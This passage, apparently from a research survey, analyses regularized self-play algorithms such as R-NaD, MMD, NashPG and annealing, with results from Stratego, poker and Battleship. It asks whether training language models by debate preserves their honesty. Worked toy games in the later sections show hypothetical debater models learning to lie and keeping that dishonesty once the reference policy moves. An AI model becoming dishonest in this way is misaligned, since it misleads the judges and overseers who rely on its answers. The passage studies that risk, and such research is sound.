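Summing the inequality over all stages shows that the steps add up to at most KL(z*||ρ0), the distance from the equilibrium to the initial reference. If ρ0 has full support, this bound is finite, so the steps must shrink to zero. The inequality also holds for every equilibrium, so the loop never approaches one by moving away from another.

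Exploitability falls in every stage in the table, but it may not always do so. The bound on exploitability after one stage in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) allows a rise. The paper also proves that the step in a stage is at most the exploitability of its reference divided by α, so a nearly unexploitable reference barely moves. In matching pennies, the starting references have an exploitability of 2.00, which limits the first step to 10. After the fourth stage, the limit on the next step is about 0.05.

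### The outer loop as a proximal-point method

The proximal-point method is a standard way to minimize a function that is hard to handle directly. It adds a penalty for distance from the current point, minimizes the sum, moves to the solution and repeats. The penalty makes each subproblem strongly convex and therefore easier than the original, yet the sequence of solutions can reach the original minimum without weakening the penalty. Yu and colleagues identify the outer loop as the Bregman version of this method, applied to a game in which one player maximizes what the other minimizes.

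The loop looks almost the same as ordinary mirror descent with a step size of 1/α. In mirror descent, which MMD becomes if we drop the reference term, the next policy is

new(a) ∝ old(a) × exp( q_old(a) / α ),

where q_old is the value of an action against the opponent's old policy. The outer loop instead uses values against the opponent's new policy:

new(a) ∝ old(a) × exp( q_new(a) / α ).

This difference decides whether play converges. In matching pennies with α = 0.2, each step near the equilibrium multiplies the distance to it by 5.1 under the first rule and divides it by 5.1 under the second. The first rule overshoots because each player responds to the opponent's previous strategy, whereas under the second the players' new strategies are responses to each other.

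The second rule is harder to use because the players can't compute q_new until they know the new policies. They train within a stage to find those policies.

### How long a stage has to last

If training replaces the reference after every single update, the penalty does nothing. At the start of a stage, the current policy and the reference are identical, and the MMD update becomes

π_new(a) ∝ ρ(a) × exp( η q_old(a) / (1+αη) ).

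This is ordinary mirror descent with a slightly smaller step. In matching pennies it spirals outward.

A few updates per stage are no better. Near equilibrium, with α and η both at 0.2 and exact action values, replacing the reference after every update increases the distance from equilibrium by about 2 percent per stage, and replacing it every five updates increases it by about 6 percent. Ten updates per stage shrink the distance by about 1 percent, twenty shrink it by 46 percent, and solving the stage exactly shrinks it by 80 percent. So a stage doesn't have to run to the end, but one that is too short can move play further from equilibrium.

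A larger α makes each stage easier to solve but shrinks the step between references. The following table shows the estimated total computation needed to bring play a hundred times closer to equilibrium in matching pennies. The estimates assume the largest step size that Sokota and colleagues' theorem allows, with each stage run until the theorem guarantees an error below 1 percent of the starting distance.

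| Regularization strength α | Updates per stage | Stages | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | about 200 |
| 0.2 | 235 | 3 | about 700 |
| 0.05 | 3,689 | 2 | about 7,400 |

The strongest penalty requires the least computation here, although it gave by far the worst play with a fixed reference. The theorem's bounds are pessimistic, and Yu and colleagues found in their experiments that a strong penalty can still be too slow when the number of stages is limited. But the loop removes the usual reason for a small α.

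Perolat and colleagues run each stage of DeepNash for a fixed number of learning steps, whether or not it has converged, and take the result as an approximate solution. They then shift the reward gradually from the old reference to the new one.

In *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*, Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2024) prove a convergence rate for stages of limited length. Their algorithm, APMD, also replaces its reference at regular intervals. At each update, it adds the slope of the penalty at the current policy to the payoffs, whereas MMD optimizes the full penalty. The proof uses squared distance instead of KL divergence and covers a wider class of games than two-player zero-sum games.

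When the players see exact payoffs, the stage length needs to grow only with the logarithm of T, the total number of updates. Exploitability then falls at least as fast as (log T)/√T. If we ignore the logarithm, halving this bound takes four times as many updates.

Noise makes the guarantee much weaker. Over T total updates, each stage must then last for a number of updates proportional to T^(4/5), so that the players can average out the errors in their payoffs. With a million updates, and ignoring constants, this means about 16 stages of 63,000 updates each. The bound on expected exploitability is (log T)/T^(1/10), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many updates, ignoring the logarithm. Training on sampled debates would have this kind of noise. Convergence could be far faster in practice than the bound guarantees, but the theory gives little reason to replace the reference often.

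### Equilibria that leave some actions unused

Yu and colleagues prove that the loop reaches a Nash equilibrium if every stage is solved exactly and the game has an equilibrium with full support. The second condition is restrictive because many games have actions that no sensible player would use. The table of judge's votes is one such game, since its only equilibrium never gives a false answer.

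The central inequality doesn't need this condition, because KL(z*||ρ) is finite as long as the reference has full support, even if z* leaves some actions unused. The difficulty comes at the end of the proof, where the policies might approach a point that reproduces itself only because it gives some good action no probability, like the pair in which both players always show heads.

Abe and colleagues state a theorem for exactly solved stages that covers KL divergence and does not assume a full-support equilibrium. Their proof shows that the policies come close to a fixed point, which they conclude is a Nash equilibrium. With KL, that conclusion is only safe for fixed points with full support. Yu and colleagues also trace the loop to work by Eckstein (1993) and by Censor, Iusem and Zenios (1998). The 1998 paper covers paramonotone problems, which don't include matching pennies, so it doesn't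 settle the question either.

For a game in which each player moves once, a direct argument is enough. By a classical theorem, every such game has an equilibrium in which the unused actions are all strictly worse than the used ones. Let z* be such an equilibrium. Since KL(z*||new) never rises, the probability of every action that z* uses stays above a fixed positive bound. A player loses payoff whenever they play any other action, and these losses are exactly the slack in the central inequality. The total slack over all stages is finite, so the probabilities of the unused actions also have a finite total and go to zero.

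Because this total is finite, some further algebra shows that the policies converge to a single limit. If an action unused at this limit did better there than the actions in use, its odds would grow by at least a fixed factor in every late stage, and its probability could not go to zero. So no unused action does better, and the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

The initial reference must still have full support. A language model meets this condition in principle because it gives nearly every text some positive probability. But training uses texts sampled from the model, and an answer with a probability of one in a billion will probably never be sampled.

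### Has anyone proved it for magnetic mirror descent?

Papers seem to disagree about whether MMD has been shown to converge when the magnet changes or its strength falls over time. Holeček and Lisý wrote in 2026 that they knew of no such result. But Yu and colleagues prove a convergence result for MMD with a changing magnet. Kubicek and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with Holeček and Lisý's, also state that both methods eventually reach a Nash equilibrium when the algorithm works on strategies for the whole game.

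The theorem contradicts the remark as written. The theorem covers iterative MMD, where each stage runs until it converges and the penalty applies to complete strategies. But Holeček and Lisý use a version of MMD that trains a neural network, and the gap they describe does exist for this kind of algorithm.

NashPG, the practical algorithm that Yu and colleagues derive from iterative MMD, has no convergence guarantee. It runs a limited number of updates per stage. It also applies the penalty at each decision the players reach, so a decision's weight depends on how often the current policies lead there, which the theorem does not allow for. The games it is used on may also have no full-support equilibrium. Yu and colleagues list all three departures from the theorem and call the algorithm a practical approximation.

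R-NaD's guarantee of exact convergence similarly assumes exactly solved stages and doesn't carry over directly to a neural network trained on samples. Kubicek and colleagues mention a recent proof for policies defined separately at each decision. If it also covers inexact stages, it would close part of this gap, but training a large network would still introduce its own errors.

### Discounting and annealing

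Lu, Zhu and Zhao (2025) reach exact equilibrium with a variant of follow-the-regularized-leader called divergence-regularized discounted aggregation, or DRDA. DRDA discounts old payoffs so their total can't outgrow the regularizer. It also adds a penalty for moving away from a reference, which it replaces between rounds. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, DRDA is guaranteed to converge eventually, but with no guaranteed rate. Like APMD and iterative MMD, it has to evaluate every decision point in the game, so none of the three can run unchanged on a game as large as debate.

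Annealing keeps the initial reference ρ0 and lowers α toward zero, whereas the outer loop replaces the reference and keeps α fixed. Under annealing, the most a player can lose by staying near ρ0 shrinks in proportion to α, so play approaches an exact Nash equilibrium.

But the penalty also stabilizes the dynamics, so a weaker penalty requires smaller steps. In matching pennies, the number of updates needed to halve the error bound grows from about 18 at α = 0.2 to about 6,900 at α = 0.01.

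Annealing has a further problem when payoffs are noisy. Near equilibrium in matching pennies, the noise gives the policies a variance roughly proportional to η/(2α − η). Lowering α alone increases this variance, and once η exceeds about 2α the policies no longer settle at all. Lowering η in proportion to α keeps the variance constant, but reducing it requires lowering η faster than α, which slows training even more.

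Yu and colleagues tested annealing on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, using payoffs estimated from sampled play. They lowered α steadily from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001, and in some runs also lowered the learning rate to zero. Exploitability fell at first but rose again as α became small, and training diverged in every setting. They say careful tuning might help. A schedule that lowered the learning rate faster than α could well do better, but training would take much longer.

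Annealing still has one attraction for oversight, which is that it never replaces ρ0. If the starting model is honest, the penalty keeps pulling the policy toward that model until the end of training, however weakly.

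## Moving references in Stratego and other large games

Each player in Stratego has 40 hidden pieces, and a game often lasts hundreds of moves. R-NaD involves solving a penalized version of the game at every stage, but nobody can solve even one exactly for a game this large. Perolat and colleagues therefore had to approximate each part of R-NaD when they built DeepNash in 2022.

### How DeepNash approximates a stage

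DeepNash's policy is a neural network. It takes the board as one player sees it and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate v of the payoff that player can expect. To improve the policy, the learner has to estimate from sampled games how good each move was.

It does this with an estimator called v-trace. Many copies of the program play in parallel while the network keeps changing, so most games that reach the learner come from a slightly older policy. V-trace corrects for this by reweighting. If the current policy is half as likely to make a certain move as the older one was, whatever followed that move counts half as much. The ratios between the two policies' probabilities multiply over a game, so a ratio of 1.1 repeated over 200 moves comes to about 190 million. V-trace therefore caps the ratios, which adds some bias but removes much of the noise. It uses R-NaD's transformed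 rewards, so its estimates include the penalties for moving away from the reference.

A sampled game shows the result of only one move at each decision. To estimate that move's value, the learner subtracts v from the result, divides by the probability of choosing the move, and adds v back. The estimate for each other move is v, apart from its penalty term. The division makes the estimates roughly right on average, but very noisy for rare moves. If a move with a probability of 1 percent turns out 0.3 better than v, its estimate is 30 above v.

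The policy update is called neural replicator dynamics, or NeuRD. The network computes a score y(a) for each move, known as a logit, and makes the move's probability proportional to exp(y(a)). An ordinary policy gradient, the usual way to train such a network, changes the logits at the rate

dy(a)/dt = π(a) × ( q(a) − q̄ ),

whereas NeuRD drops the factor π(a):

dy(a)/dt = q(a) − q̄.

If every decision had its own logits, NeuRD would give exactly the replicator dynamics that R-NaD runs inside each stage. It also lets abandoned moves come back faster than the ordinary gradient does. Suppose a move has a probability of 0.001 but has become 0.5 better than the average. Its logit rises at a rate of 0.5 under NeuRD and only 0.0005 under the ordinary gradient. This matters in self-play because the opponent keeps changing, so a move that used to be bad may become good. In a network, though, all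 decisions share the same weights, so an update for one position also affects others, and the match with the replicator dynamics is only approximate.

When a stage's fixed number of learning steps is up, the next reference is a smoothed copy of the network that averages its recent weights. If the learner switched to it at once, the penalty would suddenly drop to almost nothing, and the estimates of v, which include the penalty, would be wrong everywhere. Perolat and colleagues instead phase in the new reference over the first half of the next stage. During this time, the penalty term for a move is

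(1 − w) log( π(a) / ρ_old(a) ) + w log( π(a) / ρ_new(a) ),

with w rising steadily from 0 to 1. At a single decision, this has the same effect as a reference proportional to ρ_old(a)^(1−w) × ρ_new(a)^w. If the old reference gives heads 90 percent and the new one 50 percent, the halfway point is 75 percent.

Even after many stages, the policy gives a little probability to bad moves, and in a long game this adds up. A player with a 0.5 percent chance of blundering on each move has a 63 percent chance of blundering at least once in 200 moves. Perolat and colleagues therefore removed very unlikely moves from the policy, both while fine-tuning the network at the end of training and during play. The resulting policy no longer has full support, so it would be a poor reference for a further stage.

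### DeepNash's results

Stratego programs before DeepNash had barely reached amateur level. DeepNash won over 97 percent of its games against each program it faced, and 42 of 50 ranked games against human players on Gravon, an online Stratego platform. The Gravon results put it in the top three of the platform's all-time ranking, according to Google DeepMind (2022).

These results show that the whole system plays well, but not how close it came to equilibrium. Stratego is too large for anyone to compute exploitability, and 50 games give human opponents little chance to find a weakness and practice using it. The results also don't separate the effect of the moving reference from that of the network or the amount of training.

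DeepNash learned without any human games, and its first reference was a network with random weights, so there was nothing in it worth keeping.

### Competition from ordinary policy gradients

DeepNash's success suggested that hidden-information games need specialized algorithms, but much simpler methods may do as well. The best known is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions. With n actions and a uniform reference,

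KL(π||ρ) = log n − entropy of π,

so at a single decision the entropy bonus amounts to a penalty for distance from a fixed uniform reference. PPO with an entropy bonus is therefore close to MMD.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested whether policy gradient methods could compete with algorithms designed for games. They compared R-NaD, MMD, PPO, a relative of PPO called PPG, and three methods based on older game-solving techniques. The test games were a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million information states (situations as they look to the player who has to move), few enough that they could compute exploitability exactly.

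For every combination of game and algorithm, they tried 50 settings three times each, then ran the best five ten more times, for a total of 7,000 training runs. MMD, PPO and PPG did best and were roughly level. R-NaD came close to them or matched them in a few cases but was usually worse. Direct matches between the trained policies gave similar results.

PPO may have looked weak in earlier work because researchers gave it too small an entropy bonus. Rudolph and colleagues took their default bonus from the MMD paper, which uses more entropy regularization than is typical in single-agent problems. If that explanation is right, a strong pull toward a reference matters in these games, even if the reference never moves.

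The experiment doesn't show that moving the reference is harmful. R-NaD also differs from MMD in its policy update and in putting the penalty into the reward. Four of the five games are closely related, and all runs stopped after 10 million steps, although preliminary tests suggested that every algorithm was still improving at that point. Stopping early could particularly hurt R-NaD, which needs time to complete several stages.

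### Moving and fixed references under the same update

Yu and colleagues suspected that NeuRD was the source of R-NaD's weakness. Their algorithm, NashPG, keeps the moving reference but uses PPO for the updates between replacements. They compared it with MMD, R-NaD and two other methods on seven games, from Kuhn poker, with 12 information states, to Battleship, with at least 10³⁵. In every game except Kuhn poker, NashPG trained for 25 stages of 10,000 updates each, while MMD made the same total number of updates, 250,000, with a fixed reference. All the algorithms used the same network in a given game and shared settings such as the learning rate. This comparison comes closer than any other experiment so far to isolating the effect of moving the reference.

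Yu and colleagues first varied the regularization strength α on Kuhn and Leduc poker. Final exploitability was roughly U-shaped in α for NashPG, R-NaD and MMD, so intermediate values worked best. A small α made training too sensitive to noise. A large α biased MMD's final policy toward the reference, but for NashPG and R-NaD it mainly slowed progress from one stage to the next. Yu and colleagues chose α = 0.2, which worked well for all three algorithms in both games, and used it in every larger game.

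That choice may favor NashPG, since α biases MMD's final policy but not NashPG's. The best α for MMD might be quite different in Battleship than in a three-card poker game.

In the games where Yu and colleagues could compute exploitability exactly, NashPG usually ended with lower exploitability than MMD, though the two were about equal in Kuhn poker. For the three largest games, they trained a PPO opponent to beat each final policy and measured how much it won. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more, so they also had the policies play each other. The table shows NashPG's average payoff, with standard deviations over five training runs.

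| Game | Against MMD (fixed reference) | Against R-NaD (moving reference) |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | +0.008 ± 0.035 | +0.163 ± 0.041 |
| No-limit Texas hold'em | +0.111 ± 0.023 | +0.104 ± 0.064 |
| Battleship | +0.004 ± 0.007 | +0.107 ± 0.008 |

NashPG clearly beat MMD in poker, but its advantage in liar's dice and Battleship was within the noise. It beat R-NaD in all three games, even though both algorithms move their references. So in liar's dice and Battleship, how the algorithm updated its policy mattered much more than whether the reference moved.

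To test this, Yu and colleagues replaced NeuRD with PPO inside R-NaD and kept its transformed rewards and moving reference. The change could make results worse in the smallest games, but in larger games it closed most, and in some cases all, of the gap to NashPG. The bottleneck in larger games thus appears to be the update inside each stage. If that update is poor, the stage ends far from its regularized equilibrium, and the resulting policy becomes the next reference.

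### Different winners in Goofspiel and Battleship

Holeček and Lisý also compared R-NaD with MMD. They tested each algorithm as the policy update in NashDreamer, a system that learns a model of the game and then trains its policy partly on imagined play, and also without the learned model. Two of their games were too large for exact exploitability calculations: a 13-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes, and Battleship on a 5×5 board. For these, they trained ten PPO opponents against each policy from each side and added up the best results. The figures below are averages over ten training runs, and lower is better.

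| Algorithm | Goofspiel, 10,000 batches | Goofspiel, 30,000 batches | Battleship, 10,000 batches | Battleship, 30,000 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.83 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| R-NaD | 0.74 | 0.36 | 1.42 | 1.16 |
| NashDreamer with MMD | 0.85 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| NashDreamer with R-NaD | 0.47 | 0.17 | 1.20 | 1.17 |

R-NaD did better than MMD in Goofspiel, and MMD did better in Battleship, with and without the learned model. The Battleship results are less certain because the two algorithms' ranges overlap.

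The Goofspiel results are consistent with MMD's fixed reference holding it back. MMD's exploitability barely fell after reaching 0.74 at 20,000 batches, while R-NaD's was still falling. But Holeček and Lisý used the same generic MMD settings in every game, taken from Rudolph and colleagues' experiments, so with a weaker penalty MMD might have levelled off at a different value. A large difference in exploitability also need not produce a difference in win rate. In Goofspiel, NashDreamer with R-NaD had less than half the estimated exploitability of plain R-NaD, but Holeček and Lisý found no difference in win rate between NashDreamer and the versions without a learned model.

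### Superhuman play

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presented Ataraxos, a superhuman Stratego agent that is newer and stronger than DeepNash. Its reference probably did not move. Holeček and Lisý credit the result to MMD, which they describe as using a fixed magnet. Their remark is a brief one in a survey of related work, so it is weaker evidence than an account of the training itself, and it leaves open whether the penalty weakened over time.

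Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) also did without a specialized equilibrium-finding algorithm in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using what they call plain policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four GPUs. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Its training may still have included a fixed pull toward uniform play, since policy-gradient methods often include an entropy bonus. They found that a moving average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights, so averaging may provide some of the stability that a reference would.

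These results suggest that moving the reference brings a modest gain over a fixed uniform one. It usually lowers exploitability where researchers can measure it, and may have halved exploitability in Goofspiel. In matches, the gain is often too small to detect. Among Yu and colleagues' three large games, moving the reference gave a clear advantage only in poker. Replacing NeuRD with PPO made a larger difference in big games. Developers who want a strong player can probably keep a fixed reference if they choose α well.

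This conclusion may not carry over to a reference that strongly favors some actions. At α = 0.2, the bound given earlier limits the loss from staying near a uniform reference over 16 actions to about 0.55 at a single decision. For a reference that gives the best action a probability of one in a million, the limit is about 2.8, so moving it could gain far more.

### When the starting reference is worth keeping

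Moving the reference made play worse in one setting. Game programs often refine a policy during a match, starting from one they learned beforehand, called the blueprint. Ataraxos does this by simulating a single policy-gradient step at each decision. Kubicek and colleagues wanted to train for many steps from the current position, using R-NaD with NeuRD and the blueprint as the first reference.

In Kubicek and colleagues' simplest method, the program assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. It treats the opponent's earlier moves as chance events and solves the smaller game that remains. They tested this on rock-paper-scissors and a version of matching pennies. They treated one player as moving first in secret, so that the second player's choice became a game of its own. The blueprints were already close to equilibrium, with an exploitability below 0.02.

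When the reference moved, the policy gradually became a best response to the blueprint, and a real opponent could exploit that policy. With a fixed reference, the policy stayed near equilibrium.

Suppose the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors plays paper 34 percent of the time and rock and scissors 33 percent each. Against an opponent who plays this blueprint, scissors earns 0.01 on average, paper earns 0 and rock loses 0.01. With α = 0.2 and a fixed reference, the regularized solution plays scissors 35 percent of the time, and an opponent could win at most about 0.03 per round against it. If each solution becomes the next reference, the advantage of scissors compounds. After 50 stages, the policy plays scissors 92 percent of the time, and an opponent who switches to rock wins 0.84 per round.

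The loop still behaves in line with the convergence theorem, but it is solving the smaller game instead of the full one. In the smaller game, the opponent's choice is a chance event and can't change in response, so always playing scissors is an equilibrium, even though it is close to the worst possible policy in the full game.

Kubicek and colleagues instead changed the smaller game by letting the opponent choose at the start between continuing and taking a fixed payoff based on what the blueprint would have allowed. Solving this modified game exactly, with the right fixed payoffs, can't make the policy more exploitable than the blueprint. In practice, exploitability rose at first and then settled at a low level, slightly above the blueprint's.

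In larger games, the reference stayed fixed whenever the simpler method was used. Training during play could still improve the policy a great deal. In Battleship, it gave a win rate of over 80 percent against an opponent without it, even though the opponent's blueprint got the same amount of extra training time. The simpler method often beat the one with the extra option, although it had no guarantee against exploitation beyond the pull of the fixed reference.

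DeepNash could discard its first reference because random play contained nothing useful. A good blueprint contains what was learned from training on the whole game, including the need to stay unpredictable, which the rewards in the smaller game don't reflect.

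## How much of the initial reference survives

An honest language model contains information that the rewards may not reflect. Replacing the reference does not erase this information all at once. In a game where each player moves once, a short formula describes what happens to this information.

Each stage multiplies the old reference by an exponential of the action values and rescales the result. After K stages at strength α, the policy is therefore

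π_K(a) ∝ ρ0(a) × exp( [q_1(a) + q_2(a) + … + q_K(a)] / α ),

where q_k(a) is what action a earns against the opponent's policy at the end of stage k. The initial reference ρ0 never leaves the formula, but the total in the exponent can outweigh it. Suppose a false answer has earned 0.3 more than a true one, adding up all the stages, and α is 0.2. Its odds relative to the true answer are then exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times what they were in ρ0.

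With a fixed reference, the exponent has only one term, the value against the final opponent. What worked against earlier opponents doesn't affect where training ends.

How much honesty survives a moving reference depends on whether lying stays advantageous, is advantageous only early in training, or loses in the end. The games below illustrate these possibilities with invented payoffs. Their numbers are original calculations from the formula, not published results. Which possibility fits real debate protocols is a question for later.

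### When lying always pays

Suppose two debaters each give an honest or a dishonest answer. If both give the same kind of answer, neither gains anything. If they differ, the judge's mistakes let the dishonest debater win 0.1 from the honest one. Switching from honest to dishonest improves a debater's payoff by 0.1 whatever the opponent does, so in the only equilibrium both debaters are dishonest.

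With α = 0.2, one stage lowers the log odds of honesty by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If both players start 99 percent honest and the reference stays fixed, they end at 98.4 percent. With a moving reference, the first stage ends at the same place, but each later stage lowers the log odds by another 0.5.

| Stages at α = 0.2 | Honest answers | Exploitability | Fixed-reference α with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
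| 1 | 98.4% | 0.197 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 89% | 0.178 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.080 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.45% | 0.0009 | 0.01 |

The last column follows from the formula. K stages multiply the odds of dishonesty by exp(K × 0.1/α), and a single stage at strength α/K multiplies them by the same amount, exp(0.1/(α/K)). So after 20 stages, a penalty of 0.2 with a moving reference protects honesty no better than a penalty of 0.01 with a fixed one. If the advantage of lying changes from stage to stage, K stages still work like one stage at α/K, with each action's value averaged over the K stages.

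A more honest starting model only delays the decline. Honesty drops below one half in the tenth stage if it starts at 99 percent, and in the nineteenth if it starts at 99.99 percent. Over enough stages, even a small advantage can produce this decline. Yu and colleagues ran 25 stages at α = 0.2 in most of their games. On that schedule, an advantage of about 0.037 per stage would take a policy from 99 percent honest to 50 percent. With a fixed reference at the same α, the advantage would have to be about 0.92.

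Annealing can't prevent this either. Exploitability in this game is 0.1 times the sum of the two players' probabilities of being honest, so any method that brings it to zero must also remove the honesty. A fixed reference preserves honesty only by keeping play away from equilibrium.

### When honest and dishonest equilibria both exist

The choice of method matters more when the votes allow both honest and dishonest play. Suppose a proposer answers honestly or dishonestly, and a critic is careful or careless. The proposer wins 1 from the critic if the answer is dishonest and the critic is careless, and 0 otherwise.

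In equilibrium, the critic must always be careful, because otherwise the proposer could gain by lying. Against a careful critic, honest and dishonest answers both earn 0, so the proposer can use any mixture of them. The equilibria therefore range from complete honesty to complete dishonesty, all with value 0.

During a stage, the proposer's log odds of dishonesty rise by the critic's probability of being careless, divided by α. The critic's log odds of carelessness fall by the proposer's probability of being dishonest, divided by α. Both probabilities are taken at the end of the stage. The following results are for a moving reference with α = 0.2 that starts with the proposer dishonest 10 percent of the time and the critic careless half the time.

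| Stage | Proposer dishonest | Critic careless |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 25.2% | 22.1% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 32.2% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 0.2% |
| Limit | 32.5% | 0% |

Exploitability here equals the probability that the critic is careless, so the limit is an exact Nash equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues proved convergence only for games in which every equilibrium has full support. This game is not one of them, but the earlier direct argument for games in which each player moves once covers it.

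The proposer has become three times as dishonest, although lying no longer increases its reward. It did in the early stages, when the critic often failed to check. By the fourth stage the critic catches nearly all the lies, but a failed lie is still rewarded no less than the truth, so the votes give the proposer no incentive to return to honesty. The penalty doesn't either, because the reference is now the policy that learned to lie. The dishonesty it learned from the critic's early mistakes has therefore become permanent.

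Annealing does not keep those gains. At α = 0.2 it reaches the same policy as the first stage above, but the proposer becomes honest again as α falls.

| α, reference fixed at ρ0 | Proposer dishonest | Critic careless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25.2% | 22.1% |
| 0.05 | 17.2% | 3.1% |
| 0.02 | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 10.0% | 0.004% |
| Limit | 10% | 0% |

The proposer's log odds of dishonesty now differ from those in ρ0 only by the critic's current carelessness divided by α. Carelessness shrinks much faster than α, so this difference goes to zero. The limit is again an exact Nash equilibrium with the same value as before, so the two equilibria have the same exploitability and get the same result against a perfect opponent.

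Annealing returns the proposer to its initial rate of lying. If the starting model had lied 40 percent of the time, the proposer would have ended at 40 percent. This calculation also assumes that training solves the penalized game at each value of α. As α falls, the pull toward ρ0 weakens and, as in matching pennies, training needs many more updates. If α falls too quickly, the proposer may keep some dishonesty that slower annealing would have removed.

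With a moving reference, a stronger penalty makes the outcome worse in this game. The proposer ends 11.5 percent dishonest with α = 0.02, 33 percent with α = 0.2 and 48 percent with α = 1. The stronger penalty slows the critic as well as the proposer, so lying benefits the proposer over more stages. This qualifies the earlier conclusion that moving the reference makes a large α harmless. A large α doesn't prevent exact convergence, but it can change which equilibrium training reaches.

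In this game, the final proposer's honesty depends not only on how honest the proposer is before training but also on how well the critic checks answers before training. If the critic had been careless only 5 percent of the time in ρ0, the proposer would have ended about 13 percent dishonest at α = 0.2.

### Annealing and the nearest equilibrium

The 10 percent limit is an instance of a general rule: annealing selects the equilibrium nearest to ρ0, meaning the one with the smallest KL(equilibrium||ρ0), summed over both players. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, states this rule. For games with one move each, it follows from the central inequality of the outer loop, which Yu and colleagues proved for a different purpose:

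KL(z*||new) + KL(new||old) ≤ KL(z*||old).

Let "old" be ρ0 and "new" the regularized equilibrium at some α. Dropping the first term, which can't be negative, leaves

KL(new||ρ0) ≤ KL(z*||ρ0)

for every Nash equilibrium z* and every α. So no regularized equilibrium is farther from ρ0 than any Nash equilibrium. As α goes to zero, the regularized equilibria approach a Nash equilibrium, and that equilibrium must be at least as near to ρ0 as all the others. There is only one nearest equilibrium, because the equilibria form a convex set and KL divergence is strictly convex in its first argument.

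In the game with the careless critic, the critic's strategy is the same in every equilibrium, so only the proposer's part of the divergence varies. That part is zero when the proposer is dishonest with probability 10 percent, as in ρ0.

An older result for a single decision-maker has the same form. Weed (2018), *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, studies minimizing a linear cost under linear constraints, with an entropy bonus that acts like a penalty for distance from a uniform reference. One of Weed's inequalities implies that the penalized solution always has at least as much entropy as any true optimum, so it approaches the optimum with the most entropy as the bonus shrinks. Weed also proves that, once the bonus is small enough, the remaining error in cost shrinks exponentially in 1/α. Excess dishonesty in the last table follows a similar pattern, falling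 from 7.2 percentage points at α = 0.05 to 0.04 at α = 0.01.

In practice, the policy may become unstable before it gets that close. Leal trained policies on Kuhn poker against a fixed reference that was not itself an equilibrium, using a different penalty strength in each set of runs. Kuhn poker has a family of equilibria in which the first player bluffs with the jack, the lowest card, at any frequency from 0 to 1/3. As the penalty strength fell from 2 to 0.35, the bluffing frequency fell from 0.311 to 0.162, close to the 0.152 of the nearest equilibrium. At 0.25, training became unstable and the frequency dropped to 0.041. Even the best of these runs had an exploitability of about 0.085, which is far from equilibrium for a game this small.

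The equilibrium nearest to the starting model also need not be the most honest one. An equilibrium that preserves the model's style but changes some of its true answers could be nearer than one that preserves those answers but changes the style.

### When a moving reference also finds the nearest equilibrium

In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) conjectures that R-NaD also ends at the equilibrium nearest to its initial reference. The game with the careless critic is a counterexample. In the nearest equilibrium, the proposer is dishonest 10 percent of the time, but the moving reference ends at 32.5 percent. The conjecture also fails in this game when the initial reference is uniform. It then predicts the equilibrium with the most entropy, in which the proposer is dishonest 50 percent of the time, but with α = 0.2 the proposer ends at 57 percent.

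Leal's experiments still strongly supported the conjecture. Leal compared R-NaD, started from a uniform reference, with a method that averages play over time in 180 random games. Both methods converged in 162 of the games, and in all 162 R-NaD reached the equilibrium with the most entropy.

The construction of the random games explains why. Each contains a small game resembling matching pennies, plus one to three "safe" actions whose payoff is always the value of the game. In such games, all of a player's equilibrium strategies have the same payoff against any given move by the opponent, even a mistake. The total in the exponent can still move play toward the set of equilibria, but it can't favor one equilibrium strategy over another, so the choice among them depends only on ρ0. The limit then exactly satisfies the condition for minimizing KL divergence from ρ0, regardless of the number of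 stages.

The same thing happens to the honest critic in the first section's table of judge's votes if the judge learns to dismiss groundless attacks. Honest and dishonest critics then earn the same, so a critic that follows the honest policy 95 percent of the time in ρ0 still does so after any number of stages. A moving reference preserves honesty completely when dishonesty never gains even a temporary advantage.

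Poker equilibria do differ in how much they win against opponents who make mistakes, and the conjecture holds less well there. Leal biased the initial reference in Kuhn poker toward betting by varying amounts. R-NaD ended at an exact equilibrium every time, with a bluffing frequency between 0.08 and 0.18. This frequency moved in the same direction as that of the nearest equilibrium for moderate biases, but in the opposite direction for extreme ones. Leal attributes this reversal to the way the reference changes repeatedly during training.

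Leal's steering experiments show that a moving reference can preserve a chosen equilibrium when ρ0 is already an equilibrium. In five small games, R-NaD started from such references and ended at policies whose positions within the family of equilibria differed from the target by 0.007 on average. In Kuhn poker, with the most frequent replacements tested, the bluffing frequency drifted from a target of 0.03 to 0.069 and from a target of 0.30 to 0.318. Little change accumulates in these experiments because neither player starts out making mistakes that the other can exploit.

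An honest language model is unlikely to be an equilibrium of the debate game, so the closer analogy in these experiments is the Kuhn poker reference that was merely tilted toward the safer action. The equilibrium nearest to that reference had a bluffing frequency of 0.029, but training ended at 0.115. Leal concludes that an unstructured tilt steers the outcome, but unpredictably. All of these experiments used exact payoffs in games with at most 12 decision points, so they provide little evidence about how large the drift would be in debate.

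### When every equilibrium is honest

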